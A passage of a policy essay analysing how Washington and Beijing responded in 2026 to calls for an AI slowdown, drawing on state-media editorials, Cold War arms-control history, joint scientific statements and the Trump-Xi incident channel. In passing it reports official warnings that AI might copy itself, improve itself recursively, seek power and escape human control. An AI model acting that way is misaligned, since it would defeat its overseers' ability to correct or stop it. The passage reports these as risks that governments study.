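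It is less clear whether the Commerce Ministry was commenting on Amodei at all. Stan reports that it called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", but according to The Korea Times, the ministry was responding to an advisory in which American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. The ministry called that accusation groundless and said the United States wanted to monopolize the AI industry.

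State newspapers were harsher. An editorial in Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions targeting China". China Daily described the calls by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. It compared their plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The same editorial said that China and the United States should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and welcomed the planned talks on AI safety. Editorials in these papers usually stay close to official thinking, but they don't commit the government to anything.

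The experts quoted in the state papers committed the Chinese government to even less, though some of their arguments were better. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei is trying to slow China down while admitting he needs its cooperation. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, thought a company gains political importance and a higher valuation by describing its technology as decisive for national security. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese open-source models.

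Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI the day after Amodei's essay. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* reports that he did not mention the calls to slow down and that there was no sign of coordinated timing. His article is therefore useful evidence of how a senior official thought about AI without Amodei's prompting. He worried most about "hostile forces" using AI to manipulate public opinion, and he warned that countries with an advantage in AI might cite national security to restrict technology and monopolize standards.

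Chen opens the article by calling AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and saying China must keep the initiative, as translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026*. The law professor Henry Gao concluded that China approaches talk of AI safety in an adversarial way, according to Dima (2026) in *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI*. If Gao is right, officials who hear a warning about a common danger already suspect that another country is using the danger against them.

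Chinese officials could accept part of Amodei's warning and still reject him as the person giving it. On 14 September a Chinese standards body released an updated safety framework, drafted under the internet regulator's guidance, that named recursive self-improvement as a tendency deserving vigilance. China Daily published its attack on the American executives the same day.

### Trump's version of the same suspicion

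President Trump made almost the same inference in the opposite direction. The National's *Trump says only AI regulation needed is 'high IQ' president* (2026) reports that he wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centers and said "the only one that is happy about it is China". Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'* adds that he accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He was complaining about local opposition to data centers as much as about Amodei.

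Both governments asked who would gain from a slowdown and assumed it had been proposed to help that side. They disagreed about who would gain because they pictured different slowdowns. If the United States slowed down alone, China would catch up. If both slowed, or if chip controls slowed China more, the United States would keep or extend its lead. Amodei's plan had elements of both kinds of slowdown, so each government could see in it the one it feared. Each could also have taken the other's anger as a reason to be less suspicious, but neither seems to have done so.

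Some Chinese commentators went further, arguing in Qi's report that the American executives who want to slow down and the American officials who refuse share the aim of holding China back. If a listener expects the same statements from America whether or not it wants containment, no statement can change the listener's mind. But Ma predicted that no company would actually slow down, and events could contradict that. Someone who believes him should learn more from seeing a company stop training a model than from reading more essays.

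### Whether the suspicion is sincere or useful

The suspicion is much older than the essay. *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"* (Bishop, 2025) reports that in May 2025 China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls "to contain and suppress China". In an interview with Guancha.cn, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says the first Trump administration restricted particular companies such as Huawei. She says the Biden administration called its approach a "small yard" with a "high fence", but kept expanding the controls to cover the whole process of building advanced AI, starting with chips and the equipment to make them and later adding high-bandwidth memory and more software tools.

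A Chinese official who watched this happen might reasonably start only 10 per cent sure that the Americans were sincere. In the illustrative model, a bare call for restraint would then raise his confidence to 14 per cent, and even the costly offer would raise it only to 57 per cent.

Chinese officials also have a historical reason for suspicion. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* traces the saying "those who fall behind get beaten" to a 1931 speech by Stalin, which Mao Zedong later adapted. It describes the saying as a reason slowing development was never an option for Chinese policymakers. To an official who grew up with that saying, a proposal that leaves China seven months behind could sound dangerous even if he fully believed the warnings about runaway AI.

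The suspicion is also useful to Beijing. By attacking Amodei's motives, it avoids saying whether Chinese companies should slow down. Chinese developers want the chips he would deny them. Xi has been promoting a framework for AI governance among developing countries and presenting China as a champion of open-source AI, and an American plan that leaves China out helps his case. In June 2026, a month after the two presidents had agreed to government talks on AI, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) was already accusing American companies and politicians of putting up barriers to cooperation.

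A year before the essay, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argued in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that countries and companies promote the accounts of AI risk that suit their own interests. Her argument applies to Beijing's accounts as well as to Anthropic's. She thought governments could still learn something from the competition between these accounts while the technology was so uncertain.

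Distrust of Anthropic extends beyond China. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya complained that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in his own company. A Chinese newspaper can quote Americans like him at length, which makes its own suspicion look less partisan. An article from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance describes Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons as part of a protective layer around its deep ties with the military. The company's scruples could be sincere even though it has military customers, but observers in Beijing may more readily notice the customers.

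A rival can sincerely believe that a call for restraint is meant to contain it, even when that belief also serves its interests. A better test of sincerity would be for the other side to offer to give up something valuable. A sincere rival should then become less suspicious, while one that merely finds the suspicion useful should raise a new objection. Amodei's plan apparently made no such offer on chips, so the reaction to it doesn't show whether the suspicion is sincere.

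### Inspection and equal limits

Verification should help a rival trust an offer, because a state that intends to cheat is less likely to propose inspections that would catch it. But inspection can look like containment or spying. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, inspectors would have arrived in the Soviet Union while America still had its bombs. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries photograph each other's territory from the air, and Khrushchev dismissed the idea as espionage.

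The American seismologists who set up instruments in Kazakhstan in 1986 had more success. The Soviet Union, which was asking for restraint, had already stopped its own nuclear tests and was the first to open its territory to monitors. The instruments measured shaking in the ground and could reveal little else. An AI company that admits outside evaluators is also accepting inspection first, but Beijing will learn little from them unless they report to someone it trusts.

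A demand for inspections is weak evidence of a government's intentions until the other side accepts. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States called for inspections at short notice almost anywhere. When Moscow agreed in 1987, Washington backed away from the demand because Soviet inspectors could have entered sensitive American plants. The two sides settled for inspections of listed sites. A government that asks China to open its data centers should first decide which of its own it would open to Chinese inspectors.

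Whether equal limits answer the charge of containment depends on what they limit. A shared speed limit would leave a seven-month gap in place, while a shared ceiling on capability would let the country behind catch up, because both would stop at the same level. The leading state would lose its lead under a ceiling, so offering one would be much stronger evidence of its sincerity. A ceiling would also be harder to win support for at home, and it would protect nobody if it were set above the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

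Unequal limits have caused resentment before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japanese nationalists treated the ratio as an insult, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. But the limits held for more than a decade, and Japan had other reasons to rearm.

Americans reacted similarly when the 1972 agreement froze their intercontinental missiles at a lower number than the Soviet Union's, although America led in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that future treaties not leave the United States with inferior forces. In November 1974 President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers. The equal limit answered the American complaint and meant Brezhnev gave up an apparent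 advantage, but it was so high that neither side had to disarm much.

### Dropping export controls or separating them

Washington could drop its chip controls before asking China for restraint. This idea got a partial test in May 2025, when the Trump administration rescinded a rule that limited AI chip sales around the world. According to Bishop, researchers at an institute affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security responded with an article saying that the United States had entered the "Trump 2.0 Era" of AI containment. The test was only partial because Washington had also just warned companies everywhere against using Huawei's Ascend chips. Still, the response suggests that loosening one control while tightening another won't reassure Beijing.

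Dropping the controls would be a bigger sacrifice, but Beijing might misread that as well. Chip companies want to sell to China, and Cai describes the second Trump administration as noticeably transactional. Chinese officials could conclude that Nvidia had persuaded Washington to drop them, and learn nothing about whether the United States would hold back its own AI. To signal restraint, the United States would also have to accept a limit that Nvidia had no reason to want.

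A more modest proposal is to keep the controls but separate them from calls for safety. The Cold War offers some support for this. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 until after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Moscow still signed every major nuclear arms treaty of the period. But the Soviet Union could build missiles without Western parts, so the embargo did not determine who was ahead in the weapons under negotiation. AI developers, by contrast, need chips to build the systems that a treaty would limit.

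In The Korea Times' report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, if the United States wants China's help on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Cai's answer is to choose subjects that don't require either country to open its most sensitive technology, such as human control over nuclear weapons, common tests for dangerous capabilities and alerts about accidents. The talks of autumn 2026 fit that description. Separation therefore seems workable for shared precautions. It is much less useful for limiting the pace of development, because Chinese negotiators would know about the chip controls even if the American text didn't mention them.

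### Warnings from a rival's own scientists

Governments have less reason to suspect a warning from their own scientists than one from a rival, because their scientists gain nothing if a foreign country stays ahead. In June 1967 Robert McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defenses would speed up the arms race. Kosygin replied indignantly that defense was moral and attack immoral. He could easily have suspected that the Americans wanted to keep his country exposed to their larger arsenal. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defenses.

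The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives part of the credit to Soviet scientists, who had discussed the argument with American colleagues at private meetings and then made it to their own government. Another, simpler explanation is that by 1972 the Soviet defenses around Moscow were not working well and the Americans had begun to build a better system, so a ban had become more attractive to the Soviet government. The scientists may have helped their government see an interest it already had.

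The September framework suggests that China's official experts already take recursive self-improvement seriously. A Chinese scientist who wants more than vigilance has a harder task while Washington is tightening chip controls, because he would be recommending what the rival is also asking for. His task may be easier if Americans don't quote him as an ally. He also can't do much to persuade Washington. American intelligence analysts dismissed Soviet scientists' warnings of nuclear winter as part of a propaganda campaign, so each government probably has to hear the warning from people it trusts.

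### Statements that both sides sign

Joint statements are meant to solve this by giving both governments the same message from their own experts. The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell began in October 2023 with the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) lists five meetings, most recently in London in April 2026. The London statement warned that within a year, people with limited technical skill who were not acting for any government could have some of a state's hacking abilities. It asked countries to prepare together for such attacks and for the misuse of biology.

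A Beijing newspaper would find it hard to describe a text signed by Yao as containment. The London statement also dealt with an easy subject, since neither government gives up any of its lead by stopping criminals. The participants at the March 2024 meeting in Beijing were more ambitious. They proposed red lines, including one that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Such a limit applies equally to the country in front and the country behind. It partly overlaps with the limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei proposed in 2026, and Chinese scientists had signed it two and a half years earlier.

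The signatories could not bind any government, and it's hard to find a decision that their statements changed. The same is true of the quieter talks between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution in Washington. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, count 14 of these talks since October 2019, along with joint work on what each side means by its terms. In May 2026 the two presidents agreed to official talks, but they might have done so without this preparation. The dialogues have at least produced wording that people from both countries have accepted, so a government that wanted to make an offer that required a sacrifice could start from a text its rival's scientists had already signed.

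## Which common dangers Washington and Beijing have named

Governments have signed a few such texts. The broadest is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which the United States, China and 26 other countries accepted at a summit in England. It warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because they did not do what their makers intended. The signatories promised to study these risks and meet again but did not agree to limit anything.

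Beijing signed the shared warning even though Washington had tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China two weeks before the summit. Chip controls therefore don't always prevent such a warning, at least when it requires nothing of the signers. But of the two governments, only the United States signed the main statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and only China signed at the one after that, in Paris in February 2025.

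Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on something much narrower when they met in Peru in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting. This was easy to accept because neither side gains much by letting software launch its missiles, and a mistake by either side's software could kill millions in both countries. But nobody can check the promise from outside, and it did not ease the rivalry over technology. Within three weeks the United States had added new chip controls, and China had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

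### China's framework of September 2026

Chinese officials were writing about loss of control well before American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026. The first version of China's AI safety framework, published in 2024, warned that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The third version, released on 14 September at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan, named recursive self-improvement. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) describes this version as classifying risks and making recommendations, and mentions no limit on what companies may build. On 15 September, Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control".

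The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and official documents use it for both. In 2025 the research group China Media Project examined standards that China's internet regulator had issued in the name of AI safety. The standards listed 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Sample questions accompanying the standards tested, for instance, whether a model would identify advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power.

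When Beijing asks for "controllable" AI, then, it partly wants control over what AI says. Its warnings about runaway systems could still be sincere. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) ties China's pursuit of AI to the Communist Party's need to stay in control, and a party with that priority has reason to fear a system that obeys nobody.

### The September summit in Washington

On 25 September, as Xi's visit ended, the White House announced the incident channel and the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed both in *Urgent* (2026). The two accounts differ mainly in vocabulary. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to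 set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

An incident channel makes sense only if AI can take serious actions its owner did not order. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test. Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington was behind it, and a call from Washington might prevent retaliation. Both governments benefit from such a channel even if they are racing, so their agreement to set one up is weak evidence about whether either would slow down.

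Before the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes both remarks and Xi's more cautious statement that AI should always develop under human control. Xinhua's bulletin did not confirm Trump's description of China's position. But earlier that month Beijing had dismissed the American calls for a slowdown, so Trump may well have been right.

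The next exchange was due in November and, according to The Korea Times, would probably be the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the dialogue may have had no separate session that autumn.

### Shenzhen in November

The American chip rule of 16 November was aimed at Chinese firms that rent advanced American chips abroad. It requires licenses to ship such chips to data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

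CNA reports that Trump also put off tougher chip limits before his trip to China, telling reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". He suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed.

At the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on super intelligence. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. The same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

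The American version of what Trump and Xi agreed came mostly from interviews and a press conference. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted after the talks that Washington had not yet published its own account. On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the understanding on military AI. The Global Times report on the meeting, which relies on Xinhua, includes Xi's remark about human control but does not mention military decisions. The 2024 nuclear understanding was narrower, but both governments had put it in writing.

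Bessent also gave more than one version of the understanding in a single television interview. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. The first version would apply to a drone choosing a target, but under the last, a general could approve an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets.

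American conduct so far fits any of these versions. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that on 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Such a command could still keep people in charge of decisions. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June that aim to preserve human accountability and judgment in the use of military AI, but Congress has not passed them. If the administration backed the bills, that would give Beijing better evidence than an interview does.

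Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" in the AI race. He told the same interviewer that Chinese models were "dangerous" and that the best defense was for American laboratories to keep their lead. AsiaOne reports that he did not expect the competition to affect the military understanding. He may be right, because the understanding covers the use of AI in war and does not limit what either country builds.

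Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Gândul's *Trump confirmă participarea Rusiei la summitul G20 de la Miami* (2026) reports that on 2 December Trump was still discussing who would attend. The summit had therefore added nothing on AI by that date. AsiaOne expected the leaders to address unresolved tariff issues there.

### The article in *Qiushi*

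The strongest official Chinese warning of the autumn appeared on 16 November, the day of the chip rule, in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The article said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" can also mean something weaker, such as a "burst" of intelligence.

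The article names almost the same danger as the 2023 statement on extinction but does not call for slowing down. A few people in China have called for that. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) quoted Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said in an interview that it was "better to slow down a bit" and make superintelligence safe. The editors added that these were not necessarily the newspaper's views. A Chinese scientist can evidently say this in the state press, but no Chinese official seems to have repeated it as policy.

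Chinese companies are working towards what the September framework warned about. According to jacquesthibs, the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Beijing has some means to intervene, since companies must register a model with the internet regulator before they launch it in China. But a company could use a self-training model internally for months before launching anything, so registration might come too late.

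### Accepted and refused wordings

| Wording | Washington | Beijing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent announced it in November | Not in the Global Times report |
| AI always under human control | Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" | Xi has called for it repeatedly |
| AI could threaten human survival | Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea | An article in *Qiushi* warned of it |
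| Global rules for AI | Trump opposes them | The foreign ministry supports them |
| A slowdown or moratorium | Trump refuses | The foreign ministry and state press dismissed the American calls |

The wordings both governments accept would not change who is ahead, but a slowdown might. Trump also gave a domestic reason, saying he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

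Another explanation is that officials believe AI is dangerous but manageable. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as a technology that standards, testing and state oversight can contain. It quotes Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI, who thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but rank and describe them differently. An official who trusts oversight would see little reason to stop, and could sincerely repeat the phrase "human control" to mean that his own government's controls are good enough.

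The phrase is also vague enough for both governments to accept without agreeing on much. An American general may take it to mean that an officer approves a strike, while a Chinese regulator may take it to mean that the state supervises the model. People who warn about superintelligence mean that someone could still correct the system or switch it off. Neither government has said publicly how it would check that any of these conditions is met.

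The two governments also disagree about global rules. Beijing wants the United Nations to play the main role, and in July it launched a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, according to Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026). China would have more influence over such rules than over rules written in Washington, so its support for them is weak evidence that it would accept a tight limit on its own laboratories.

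Beijing's response to a proposed limit on self-training models could help distinguish between these explanations. If Beijing refuses a slowdown only because the United States would stay ahead, it might accept a limit that applied to both countries. If it thinks the danger is manageable, it would probably refuse that limit too. Beijing could also act alone by requiring Zhipu to get approval before a model trains its successor. That would burden a Chinese company, which the framework's call for vigilance does not.

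### What else was pressing on both sides

The incident channel was announced 13 days after Amodei's essay, but the essay did not necessarily prompt it. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to government talks on AI. In July, the attack on Hugging Face gave both governments a practical reason to want a way of reporting accidents. Xi also called for international cooperation on AI at a conference in Shanghai that month, and he had used language about control even earlier.

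Both leaders were also under pressure over trade. A tariff truce was due to expire on 10 January, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told Bloomberg that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". Trump had just lost both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections and, according to one analyst CNA interviewed, "desperately needed a win". Each leader could easily offer the other a friendly sentence about AI safety. But the same interests can also hinder safety talks. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thought the chance of such talks had probably narrowed after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing no longer knew whom to talk to in Washington.

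Western warnings have at least reached the people who write for the Party. Zhong Yan (2026) published a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website in July about who would take the blame if AI got out of control. Zhong retold the Hugging Face attack and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips, and cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that humans would lose control completely. Zhong concluded that the world must never refuse to develop AI, and that the attack showed where America's lax approach to safety leads.
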